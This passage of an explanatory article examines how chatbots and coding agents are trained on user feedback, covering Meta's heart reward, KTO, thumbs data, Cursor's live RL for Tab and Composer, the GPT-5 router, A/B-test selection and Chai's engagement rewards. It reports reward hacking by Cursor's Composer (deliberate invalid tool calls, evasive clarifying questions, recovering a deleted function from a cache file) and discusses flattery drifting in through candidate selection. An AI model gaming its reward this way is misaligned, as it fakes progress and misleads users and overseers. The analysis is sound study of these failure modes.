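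Finally, the team trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, changing only the weight on the heart reward. Two other reward models scored helpfulness and safety, with fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Heart rate in the live test | Helpfulness score | Safety violations on test prompts | Replies containing "bye" |
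|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.1% of messages | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 9.7% higher | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 28% higher | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, at 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The 9.7% gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 19%. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because the team treated every prompt as an independent trial, although the test assigned whole users to each version and one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts.

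Han and colleagues report a 16% loss of helpfulness at the highest weight, but this percentage is hard to interpret because reward scores of this type have no natural zero. If the scores are on the usual Bradley–Terry scale, the gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original model's answer about 56% of the time, which is a noticeable loss of quality. In the introduction, Han and colleagues claim a rise in hearts of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is too favourable to the most heavily trained version.

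The style changed more visibly. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Average length hardly changed because the team had made sure the classifier gave it little weight. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The more heavily trained one sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and when a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye turn after turn.

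A rating of a single reply doesn't show whether another reply would have been better. People often leave a heart as they finish a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The user was leaving happy anyway, so the heart gave no evidence that "bye" was better than another reply. Comparing two replies to the same message would have tested that directly. Han and colleagues instead suggest that future work count the heart reward only when the helpfulness score is already high.

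### Learning from single labels without a reward model

Developers can also train the assistant directly on thumbs, much as direct preference optimisation (DPO) does with pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced the best-known method. It borrows DPO's implied reward, r, here simply the logarithm of how much more likely training has made an answer. With no rejected answer available, KTO compares r with z, the average r over all the answers the model now gives, which equals the KL divergence from the starting model. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the value that each label contributes:

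- thumbs-up: weight × σ(β(r − z))
- thumbs-down: weight × σ(β(z − r))

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharply it does so. Training adjusts the model to raise the total value, which pushes liked answers above the average and disliked ones below it.

With β at 1 and z at 0, a liked answer has a value of 0.50 if its probability hasn't changed, 0.67 if its probability has doubled, and 0.95 if it has become twenty times as likely. At twenty times, the training push is less than a fifth as strong as at the start. It is just as weak for a liked answer that training has made twenty times less likely. A stray click that contradicts most of the other data therefore does less damage, but the model also learns less from a user who has noticed something others missed.

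Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) is named after two psychologists who found that people feel losses more strongly than gains, typically by a factor of about 2.25. A developer can build in this asymmetry by giving thumbs-downs a larger weight, but it isn't automatic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which still presents KTO as a way to use thumbs data directly, gives 1.0 as the default for both weights.

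Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. KTO could match DPO with up to 90% fewer examples of good answers, which is useful if a product collects mostly complaints. For the main comparison, they split existing preference pairs into separate good and bad examples. They argue that KTO's success doesn't depend on the data coming from pairs, but such data shows little about how well KTO works when users choose whether to click.

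### Trying it on real conversations

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested KTO on messier data from two public chat collections. LMSYS came from Chatbot Arena, and WildChat came from people who received free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations. The researchers had a language model find follow-up messages that praised or criticised the previous answer, and used these in place of thumbs. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models to repeat the praised answers and avoid the criticised ones.

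The results were mixed across the two models. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-turn questions, Vicuna stayed at 6.09 with LMSYS data and rose slightly to 6.15 with WildChat data. On WildBench, a harder set drawn from real requests, it fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS data and to 24.3 with WildChat data. Mistral started much lower and improved on both tests with WildChat data, but with LMSYS data it improved clearly only on MT-Bench.

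Liu and colleagues also tried using the content of complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, rewrite 20,000 criticised answers, either with the user's complaint or from the original question alone, and trained the smaller models to imitate the rewrites. Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaints raised Vicuna's MT-Bench score from 6.53 to 6.68 with LMSYS data and from 6.38 to 6.86 with WildChat data, but lowered its WildBench score by more than four points with both datasets. They suggest that WildBench requests are already precise, so training a model to infer unstated wishes may make it follow clear instructions less closely.

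Some of the noise probably came from the detector. When Liu and colleagues checked it against their own labels for whole conversations, it correctly sorted messages into praise, complaint or neither only 55% of the time. A thumbs click needs no such detection, so the KTO result may understate what a model could learn from clicks. But a click lacks the explanation that a written complaint contains.

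Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that earlier tests were biased against feedback. They planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions, for example by deleting a crucial condition from a database command, then asked models to improve each answer with or without simulated feedback. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 43% to 78% for a small model and from 86% to 96% for a larger one. On complaints from real conversations, feedback raised the small model's rate from 26% to 53% and the larger one's from 70% to 89%.

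But a language model acting as judge often preferred the version written without feedback. In the real cases where only the feedback version had fixed the problem, the judge chose it 54% of the time for the small model and 34% for the larger one. A company that uses such a judge to decide whether user feedback helps could discard a useful signal.

The figures for planted errors are stronger evidence than those for real complaints. Another language model graded whether each fix worked, and its ratings agreed well with those of human checkers on the planted errors (kappa 0.81) but poorly on the real complaints (0.24). The grading also favoured versions written with the complaint in view, because it checked whether an answer addressed the complaint.

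### Is a thumbs-down worth more than a thumbs-up?

In its account of the withdrawn GPT‑4o update, OpenAI described thumbs data as often useful because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". The BlenderBot data can be used to check this kind of claim. Xu and colleagues had three crowdworkers judge each message in a large sample, without relying on the user's rating. The crowdworkers considered 82.5% of unrated messages good, compared with 89.7% of messages with a thumbs-up and about 49% of messages with a thumbs-down (averaged over the reasons users gave).

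A thumbs-up multiplied the odds that a message was good by about 1.8, while a thumbs-down divided them by about five, so a thumbs-down was considerably more informative. One reason is that most messages were already good, so a thumbs-up could not much raise the estimated chance that a message was good.

Crowdworkers saw nothing wrong with about half of the disliked messages, so "usually" is still generous by their standard. The share varied greatly with the reason users gave, and was only 38% for messages marked as off topic but 71% for those marked "other". *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reported an earlier check on a smaller version of the bot, in which crowdworkers agreed with 79% of dislikes and 70% of likes. Dislikes were again more reliable than likes, but by a smaller margin.

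Better models could make a thumbs-down a less reliable sign of a bad answer. If 98% of answers were good and a thumbs-down still cut the odds that an answer was good by a factor of five, about 91% of disliked answers would be good. These numbers are hypothetical, and today's users may complain about different things, but a company can't assume that a rule of thumb from 2022 still holds.

A user's complaint can still be valid when a crowdworker approves of the response. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it isn't vegan has a real complaint, but the recipe may suit most other people. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort written complaints by whether they should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it put only 48% in that group. Human reviewers agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions. If thumbs-downs are similar, about half would mislead a model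 that treated them as general lessons, even when the user had a valid complaint.

Thumbs-downs are better used to find problems, with someone else deciding what each problem was. According to Cooper and Zafiroglu, OpenAI combined answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as non-factual with further labelled comparisons, and used them to train reward models that made GPT‑4 less prone to false statements than GPT‑3.5. Meta similarly trained a reward model for BlenderBot on crowdworkers' judgements and users' ratings, then used it to teach the bot which replies to repeat or avoid. The share of BlenderBot's replies that evaluators considered good rose from 85.3% to 94.4%.

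Developers need to check praise too, because users sometimes approve of things developers don't want. In the LMSYS chats, Liu and colleagues found that praise often came after users had bypassed a model's safety rules. In WildChat, praise tended to follow clear and demanding requests. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this problem, analysed more than 500,000 interactions with Anthropic's Claude that users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down from late 2024 to late 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, or lead them to hand over moral judgements and personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. This shows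 that a thumbs-up is weak evidence that a conversation was good for the user. It doesn't show that users liked the risky parts, because the researchers treated each rating as a verdict on the whole conversation and had no alternative reply for comparison.

A thumbs-down helps little in these cases because it depends on the user noticing a fault. Someone who receives a convincing but wrong explanation of a contract does not know to complain. OpenAI's remark concerns only the answers that people reject, so it can be true even if many of the worst answers never receive a thumbs-down.

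The mix of ratings can also shift as a model improves. Sharma and colleagues found that risky conversations became more common in the rated data during 2025. One of several possible explanations they offer is that people had fewer plain failures to complain about, so emotional and personal conversations made up a larger share of the ratings. If so, a reward model retrained each year on the latest ratings would learn less about broken code and more about comfort, even if no user's preferences had changed.

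## Can a model be trained on what users do instead of what they say?

Most people never rate an answer, but almost everyone who uses a coding assistant reacts to it. A programmer accepts a suggestion or types past it, keeps the new code or deletes it, and moves on to the next task or writes back to complain. Developers call these reactions *implicit feedback* when they use them to judge the model's output. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, retrains its coding model, Composer, on programmers' reactions to the version they are currently using, and can release an update every few hours.

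### Rewarding a key press

Cursor first tried this on a simpler product called Tab. Each time a programmer types or moves the cursor, Tab predicts her next edit and may show it as a suggestion, which she accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day.

Jain explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer has a probability p of accepting, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

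0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns a reward of 0.15 on average, so training makes it more likely to appear. One with a 10% chance earns −0.15, so training pushes the model towards showing nothing. With these rewards, one accepted suggestion offsets three rejected ones. The company sets that ratio, although some programmers mind interruptions far more than others. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and possible follow-up edits elsewhere in the code.

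The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. GitHub, which makes the rival assistant Copilot, published similar figures for its own next-edit model. GitHub trains that model against an AI grader and uses programmers' behaviour only to choose between candidate models that have already been trained. The last column below is the product of the first two changes, assuming that both are relative and that programmers had the same number of opportunities to see a suggestion.

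| Release (2025) | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot next edit, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot next edit, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | no change |
| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot next edit, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4.5% |

In the last three releases, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw far fewer unwanted ones. This helps them, but it is weak evidence that the models got better at predicting edits. If Tab had merely stopped showing the 21% of suggestions that nobody ever accepted, its acceptance rate would have risen by 27%.

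A high acceptance rate can also come from suggestions that barely help. Suppose one model suggests ten closing brackets and a programmer accepts nine, while another suggests ten 40-character lines and she accepts four, later deleting one. The first model has the higher acceptance rate, 90% against 40%, but it saves her nine keystrokes and the second leaves 120 characters in her file. GitHub originally aimed for the highest acceptance rate possible in Copilot. The company's *The road to better completions* (October 2025) acknowledges that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also tracks how many characters programmers accept and keep, which rose by 20% with its new completion model.

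Counting retained characters could encourage a model to pad its code with comments, because many programmers will leave a harmless comment where it is. An early version of GitHub's model, trained with reinforcement learning, produced overlong completions with too many comments, and GitHub had to penalise unnecessary commentary. GitHub doesn't say which reward caused the padding.

### Composer's five-hour loop

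Composer does much larger jobs than Tab. It is an *agent*, a model that carries out a request in many steps, reading files, running commands and editing code across a project. Cursor had trained it mainly on simulated tasks, which reproduce a programmer's computer well but reproduce the programmer badly. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), describe a loop that uses real programmers instead:

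1. Cursor serves a *checkpoint*, a saved version of the model, to its users.
2. Software in the editor records how they respond. Cursor gathers billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from these sessions and condenses the responses into rewards.
3. Engineers' training code computes how to adjust the model's weights, and updates them.
4. The new version goes through a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench.
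5. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor deploys the new version and starts again.

One cycle takes about five hours. Cursor has not published the reward formula. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, declined to describe the simulated-task reward. On live training, he said only that his team looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about something the model produced.

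The measures Cursor uses in A/B tests suggest which user behavior might serve as a training signal. Heule and Katz describe two of them in *Continually improving our agent harness*, both used to test changes to the software around the model. The *keep rate* is the fraction of the agent's code changes still in the user's project after fixed periods of time. The other measure uses a language model to judge from the user's next message whether she was satisfied. Moving on to a new feature suggests that the code worked, and pasting in an error report suggests that it didn't.

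Jackson and colleagues report similar measures for Composer 1.5, from A/B tests of the retrained model:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits persist in the project | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, but the first two are small. The only evidence is the company's own post, which gives no baselines, sample sizes or margins of error. If 10% of users had been sending dissatisfied follow-ups, a relative fall of 3.13% would leave 9.7%. The drop in waiting time complicates the comparison, because people may complain less about the same code when it arrives sooner. Cursor's reward is also probably built from kept edits and dissatisfied messages, in which case the test relies on the same kind of evidence as the reward.

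### Why the loop needs so much data, and needs it fresh

Small improvements are hard to see in individual sessions. If 80% of edits persisted before training (an invented figure) and the 2.28% gain raised that to 81.8%, detecting the difference would take about 7,300 edits from each version, by the statistical standard used earlier for votes. A single five-hour update presumably achieves only part of that gain, and detecting a tenth of it would take about 750,000 edits from each version. Jackson and colleagues call the objective noisy and say it needs large batches before any progress appears.

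A live session is also less informative than a simulated one. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied much of Cursor's training infrastructure, explained in the Sequoia interview that in a simulation the model can try the same task 16 or 128 times. Training can then compare the attempts with each other, so the difficulty of the task cancels out, as it does in a pairwise preference. With a real programmer, the model gets one attempt, so it takes a great many sessions to tell good work from an easy request.

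Developers can't simply add old sessions to get more training data. Tab's training method estimates how to change the model's weights from its actions and the rewards they earned. The estimate is valid only if those actions came from the model being changed. Training on data from the current model is called *on-policy*. Suppose last week's Composer made too many unrequested edits and training has since corrected this. Training on last week's complaints would still push the model to edit less, and it would soon edit too little. Jackson and colleagues give this risk of overshooting as one reason for Composer's fast training cycle. Tab's cycle was faster still, at 1.5 to 2 hours.

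### Two ways to earn reward without helping

Cursor's engineers found two flaws in the reward that made Composer behave worse. The first concerned *tool calls*, the instructions by which the model reads a file or runs a command. Cursor originally left sessions with an invalid call out of the training data. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and a difficult task has a 30% chance of success. A genuine attempt then earns −0.4 on average, while an invalid call earns nothing. Training made genuine attempts at such tasks less likely but did not discourage invalid calls, so the model increasingly produced invalid calls on tasks it would probably have failed. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

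The second flaw was that Composer could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking a question instead of making an edit, because part of the reward depended on its edits. Asking for clarification is often right when a request is vague, but the reward never gave the model a reason to stop asking. Composer began to ask questions where an edit would have been risky, and the share of replies containing edits fell. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function.

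Jackson and colleagues argue that training on live users makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to sustain. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, but real users want their work done and will object, so each trick in effect becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward by definition means a better model.

That last step assumes what is in doubt. In both examples, the reward did not capture what users wanted, and users' objections couldn't correct it automatically. A programmer annoyed by a broken tool call did not affect training, because Cursor was discarding her session. In the example about questions, Cursor's staff noticed an unusual trend in a figure and fixed the reward by hand.

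Staff can catch tricks in simulations too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes a simulated task in which the model had to rebuild a deleted function. The model reconstructed the function's signature from a leftover cache file, and Cursor discovered this with automated monitoring. Live users do help with tricks they can see and dislike, such as pointless questions. They help much less with code that hides an error message or passes a test without solving the problem, because the programmer may be happy with it for months. Such tricks can survive training on live users and even earn reward.

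Training on real sessions has the clear advantage of removing the mismatch between artificial environments and production. Cassano said that models in an artificial environment sometimes use tricks that earn reward there but wouldn't appear in production.

### How much training still happens in simulation

Cassano said that a coding model must already be good before a company can start refining it with users' live reactions. People won't use a bad model, so it gets no feedback. Dzhulgakov called live training "the cherry on top". Cassano also said that the method is currently inefficient because expensive processors sit idle while the company waits for users to respond.

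Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the model's initial training. The company started with Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and continued pretraining it on a large dataset made up mostly of code. It then used reinforcement learning on a large set of tasks in environments that imitate real Cursor sessions. The model made several attempts at each task and received rewards for correct, concise code that followed good engineering practice. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench, compared with 36.0 for the original Kimi model and 44.2 for Composer 1.5. The main text mentions no reward from live users.

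Users' preferences still entered this stage, but through Cursor's staff. The company added rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as leaving to-do lists unfinished. It also penalised long sessions, with a larger penalty for each extra step on quick jobs than on long ones, because programmers notice delays most when the request is simple. When engineers saw the model writing long passages of reasoning in code comments, they could add another reward to discourage it. CursorBench, the test that a live-trained checkpoint must pass, also consists of tasks from the company's own engineers.

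Cursor has increased the simulated share of training, using 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. One type of task requires rebuilding a feature that a model has removed from working software, and existing tests check the result. The benchmark gains from this work and the A/B gains from live training are measured on different scales, so they can't be compared to find how much of Composer's quality comes from users. But in the published order of training, live feedback is a finishing step.

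### Which model should answer?

OpenAI used behaviour for a narrower purpose in GPT‑5, released in August 2025. In ChatGPT, a *router* sent each message to either a fast model or a slower one that reasons at length. According to the *GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI continuously trained the router on signals including when users switch models, how often they prefer particular responses, and measured correctness.

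Switching models is the implicit signal. A user who gets a quick answer to a tax question and then selects the reasoning model by hand probably thought the question needed more work. Response preferences are closer to the stated choices that train reward models. Correctness doesn't depend on approval, so it can counteract the other two signals when users like a wrong answer. Training the router on these signals changes which model the user gets, but doesn't by itself change how either model writes.

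A switch is still ambiguous, because the user may want a better answer, a faster one, or the style of an older model. Fortune (2025) reported that many customers complained after the launch about losing favourite models, and that many had assumed GPT‑5 was a single model. People who don't know that a router exists can't give feedback on its choices. The people who switch are also unusual. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, fewer than 1% of free users had used reasoning models before the router, which raised the figure to 7%. Among Plus subscribers, it rose from 7% to 24%.

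In December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheaper plan. The company said feedback showed that these users preferred the ordinary chat experience. Gizmodo attributed the change to cost in an article headlined *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Both explanations may be right, since reasoning models are slower and cost more to run. The router that did the switching had also been sending messages that showed signs of distress to models better suited to handle them, and users' preference for speed gives no reason to keep that function. OpenAI said its newer default model did better on safety tests.

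Later versions of ChatGPT let users state their preferences more directly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* describes a setting that turns automatic switching on or off, and with GPT‑6, OpenAI lets users choose how much ChatGPT thinks.

### A kept edit or a liked answer?

A programmer's decision to keep a model's code edit is usually better evidence of usefulness than a thumbs-up on a chat answer, which may only reflect warm phrasing. The programmer has to work with the code afterwards, and a compiler or test will expose some mistakes whether she likes the answer or not. Keeping an edit also takes no extra effort, so this evidence covers far more people than the few who click a rating. Chat rarely produces comparable evidence. A person who follows bad advice about a contract does so outside the product, and the company sees little more than whether she comes back.

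The advantage shrinks when the programmer can't judge the code. An edit with a security flaw that no one notices counts as kept, as does a copied block of code that will make the project harder to maintain. Good code is also sometimes deleted because the project changed direction, or because it was a temporary script for finding a bug and is no longer needed. Some of these errors are random, but others favour small, cautious edits, which are likely to survive intact more often than ambitious ones. A reward based on the keep rate alone would therefore favour a one-line patch over a rewrite that solved the underlying problem but needed some adjustment.

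Acceptance also depends on the user. Cursor found that newer programmers accept Tab's suggestions more readily, while experienced programmers accept more of what agents write. Agent acceptances were about 6% higher for each additional standard deviation of experience. A separate Cursor analysis found that the most engaged 10% of users accounted for nearly two-thirds of all tokens over four weeks. If every session counts equally, the model mostly learns from the habits of that group, which may differ from those of a student who opens the editor once a week.

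Even the definition of a rejection can introduce bias. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an independent reconstruction of Cursor's method, counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds or makes another edit. Interruptions such as phone calls cause false rejections at random, but the time limit systematically penalises suggestions that are long or require thought, because they take longer to evaluate.

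Follow-up messages are closer to stated opinions and have the same problems. A language model has to identify which messages express dissatisfaction, and the similar detector that Liu and colleagues used for chat was often wrong. A new error report may concern a different part of the program. If an agent wrongly says that everything works, the user may not complain until after the session has entered training.

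Jackson and colleagues say that Composer currently gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, because most interactions are short. They expect agents to work for hours before anyone looks at the result, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, since the user would be judging finished work. Later feedback would reflect more of the bugs that surface the same day, but it would be harder to tell which of several hundred steps had caused them.

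## What do A/B tests and retention figures select?

An edit that a user keeps is evidence about one piece of work, whereas an A/B test compares entire models after training. The test assigns users to models at random, so a large enough difference in behaviour between the groups must come from the models.

An A/B test doesn't change a model's weights, but it affects later models because the company releases the winner and builds on its *recipe*, the combination of data, reward signals and settings that produced it. If two candidates differ only in how much user approval counted in training, the company carries the winner's setting into the next round and drops the other.

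Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe one such round in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. For the GPT‑4o update of April 2025, engineers made many versions with slightly different recipes. OpenAI kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations and tested those on users. The version that stood out in the user tests, known internally as HH, was the one OpenAI withdrew days after its release. Users therefore influenced only the final choice, among behaviours that engineers had already produced and OpenAI had already screened.

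### How far the best of n can move a model

If candidates' scores follow a bell curve, the best candidate's expected lead over the average depends only on how many candidates there are and how widely the scores vary. Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* works through several ways to compute this lead. Cook's *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) tabulates the expected distance between the best and worst scores, which is twice the lead.

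| Candidates | Expected lead of the best over the average, in standard deviations | Most information the choice can carry, log₂(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1 bit |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 bits |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.3 bits |
| 27 | about 2.0 | 4.8 bits |
| 100 | 2.51 | 6.6 bits |

Suppose the share of users who return the next day varies between candidates with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Picking the best of five then gains 0.23 points on average, and picking the best of 100 gains 0.50. Testing 20 times as many candidates only roughly doubles the gain, because the gain grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. The same applies when a company privately tests variants on a public leaderboard.

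The figures in the last column limit how precisely users can specify a model. A company that releases five updates a year, each the best of five candidates, takes in at most 11.6 bits of user choice this way. That is about enough to pick one item from a list of 3,100, but far too little to describe a personality. A few bits can still move a model a long way in one direction if every round favours the same thing.

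To take invented numbers, suppose a candidate's flattery has a correlation of 0.5 with its test score. The highest-scoring of five candidates will then be, on average, 0.58 standard deviations more flattering than the average candidate, even if nobody wanted flattery. If each new set of candidates varies just as widely around the previous winner, five rounds move the model by 2.9 standard deviations. Only about one in 500 of the original candidates would have been that flattering. The A/B test won't stop this drift, but it stops if someone measures flattery and rejects the most flattering candidates.

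### Why the winner looks better than it is

So far the scores have been exact. If they instead contain random error and all five candidates are equally good, the highest score will still average 1.16 standard errors above the mean, entirely by chance. The standard error is the typical size of the random error in a group's average.

Most real tests fall somewhere in between. If true return rates vary by 0.2 points and the random error is also 0.2 points, which is what 60,000 users per candidate would give at a return rate of 40%, the best of five will measure 0.33 points above the average. Its true lead is half that. In general, the share of a winner's lead that is real is

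true variance / (true variance + error variance)

Statisticians call this overstatement the *winner's curse*. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) distinguish two versions of it from the loss caused by picking the wrong candidate. Suppose model A truly brings back 40.4% of users and model B 40.0%, but the test happens to measure 40.3% for A and 40.6% for B, so the company releases B.

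- B's measured result is 0.6 points above its own true value (the *selective* winner's curse).
- It is 0.2 points above the true value of the best model, A (the *global* winner's curse).
- By releasing B the company loses 0.4 points (the *regret*).

The selective curse minus the global curse always equals the regret. Regret depends only on which model the company picks, so to keep regret low, the company does well to choose by the raw scores. Estimating the size of the winner's advantage accurately takes more care. Berman and colleagues compared several corrections in simulations and found none that was best throughout. The uncorrected score had the least bias when the candidates differed a lot, but *cross-fitting* did better when they were nearly equal. Cross-fitting picks the winner on one part of the data, measures it on another, and then swaps the parts.

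The winner's curse gets worse when a company counts only results that clear a threshold. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) notes that technology companies can declare ineffective or barely effective ideas winners this way, and that the bias grows with more noise or a higher threshold. In a test with 235,000 users per group, a change that truly raises daily return by 0.1 points will reach the usual level of statistical significance about one time in ten, and when it does, its measured gain will average about 0.35 points. Adding up such wins over a year inflates the total. According to *MUSE* (2025), Lee and Shen studied this problem for large-scale A/B testing in 2018.

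A winning candidate's measured lead is, on average, too large. This matters most when staff have to weigh that lead against evidence that isn't numerical, such as an expert's sense that the candidate is slightly off. OpenAI has not published the margins by which its candidates won, so outsiders can't tell whether inflated leads have ever changed a release decision.

### How many users does a small effect need?

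The number of users each group needs, by the same statistical standard as before, is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two return rates. Detecting a rise from 40% to 40.4% takes about 235,000 users per group, and halving the effect quadruples the number. When ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, a test of this size needed only 0.06% of them. A rival with 100,000 users could put every one of them in the test and still reliably detect only a rise of about 0.9 points or more. Only very large products can therefore steer by effects this small.

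If the number of account holders stays the same, a rise from 40% to 40.4% in the share who use the product daily means 1% more daily users. Five such gains in a row compound to 5.1%, so even an effect this small is worth money.

Asking people to compare two answers directly requires far fewer people. *Grok 4.1* (2025) describes how xAI did this for its Grok chatbot. From 1 to 14 November 2025, xAI sent a growing share of its traffic to preliminary versions of the new model without announcing them. In blind comparisons during those two weeks, users preferred Grok 4.1 to the previous model 64.78% of the time. A preference that clear, equal to a gap of 0.61 on the Bradley–Terry scale, takes only about 80 votes to establish.

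xAI published neither the number of votes nor how it counted ties, and a choice between two answers says nothing about whether anyone came back. But the comparison had one advantage over OpenAI's test in April 2025. According to xAI, the rewards for style and personality in Grok 4.1's training came from other AI models acting as judges, so the live votes were not simply a repeat of the training signal. They could still share its biases. People and AI judges may both like a warmer reply, and xAI's own example of progress is a longer, more tender answer to someone who misses their cat.

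### Which answer brought the user back?

Retention over a day, a week or a month looks like a better measure than a thumbs-up because coming back takes effort and reflects more than one moment. But retention is very hard to turn into a reward.

Suppose the cook with the egg question also asks ChatGPT about a train, a rash and a birthday card, gets twenty answers in all, and comes back the next morning. Any of the answers might have brought her back, or she may just have an exam to study for. Her return is a single yes or no that has to be divided among all twenty answers. An experiment could in principle isolate one kind of answer, but the effects would be tiny. Detecting a change of 0.1 percentage points in daily return from a different way of answering train questions would take about 3.8 million users per group.

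Retention is also slow to measure. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* that measuring 30-day retention means keeping the same group of users on the same chatbot for 30 days. A company that updates its model every few weeks may choose the next version before it has the 30-day figure for the last one.

Retention mostly influences training indirectly. A company can use it to choose between finished candidates. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did this with HH, which users were more likely to return to daily. A company can also find a signal that predicts retention but can be measured sooner, and use that as a reward. Or it can set a target for the number of users and leave staff to work out how to meet it.

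### Chai's experiment with predicted engagement

Irvine and colleagues predicted engagement at Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with invented friends, mentors and fictional characters. Their early 2023 experiment used GPT‑J, which has 6 billion parameters and is very small by today's standards, but it is still unusually informative because the company published 30-day results from live users.

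To avoid paying annotators, the team derived labels from users' behaviour. In one scheme, a reply counted as engaging if the user continued the conversation and unengaging if it was the last reply. In another, a reply counted as bad if the user pressed the button for a different one. A third combined the two. The researchers trained a small reward model on each, drawing on a collection of 50 million partial conversations. The chatbot, whose weights they never changed to fit these rewards, wrote four replies to each message, and the user saw the one that the reward model scored highest. This is best-of-n selection again, but it supplies up to two bits per message, whereas a release decision supplies a couple of bits every few months.

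A separate group of at least 10,000 new users then talked to each version for 30 days. The table shows the changes relative to a chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Length of conversations | Requests for a different reply | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User carries on | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
| User doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
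| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

The reward that lengthened conversations the most did the least for retention. If the margins are standard errors, the gap between 12.1% and 24.7% is about twice its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Even so, the result shows how easily a company can choose the wrong proxy. Chai usually measured conversation length over about twelve hours and ran the 30-day test only on systems that beat the previous best. A reward model that lengthened conversations by 3.6% would normally not have reached the 30-day test, and Chai would not have learned that its gain in retention was about twice as large.

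The labels are also biased because they depend on where a message falls in the conversation, not only on its quality. Chai's first scheme marks down the final reply whether the user left because it was dull, because the bus arrived, or because she got what she came for. A model rewarded for continued conversation would probably learn to avoid replies that let people leave. Meta's heart reward had the opposite bias. People left hearts as they said goodbye, so the model learned to say goodbye too often.

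Some of what Irvine and colleagues measured did not reflect the quality of replies. Adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%, and adding two seconds shortened them by 6%. Star ratings were a weak guide because 84% of them were the maximum of four stars.

The paper has weaknesses as evidence. It has placeholders where some results should be, and it gives the retention gains only in relative terms, so the 30.3% could mean a rise from 10% to 13% or from 2% to 2.6%. The authors took engagement and entertainment to be the point of a social chatbot, so they did not measure whether people were better off for coming back. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a later paper on the Chai platform, warns that retention may not match what is of interest and replaces it with the average time each visiting user spends, which is no closer to measuring a benefit.

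### OpenAI's target for daily users

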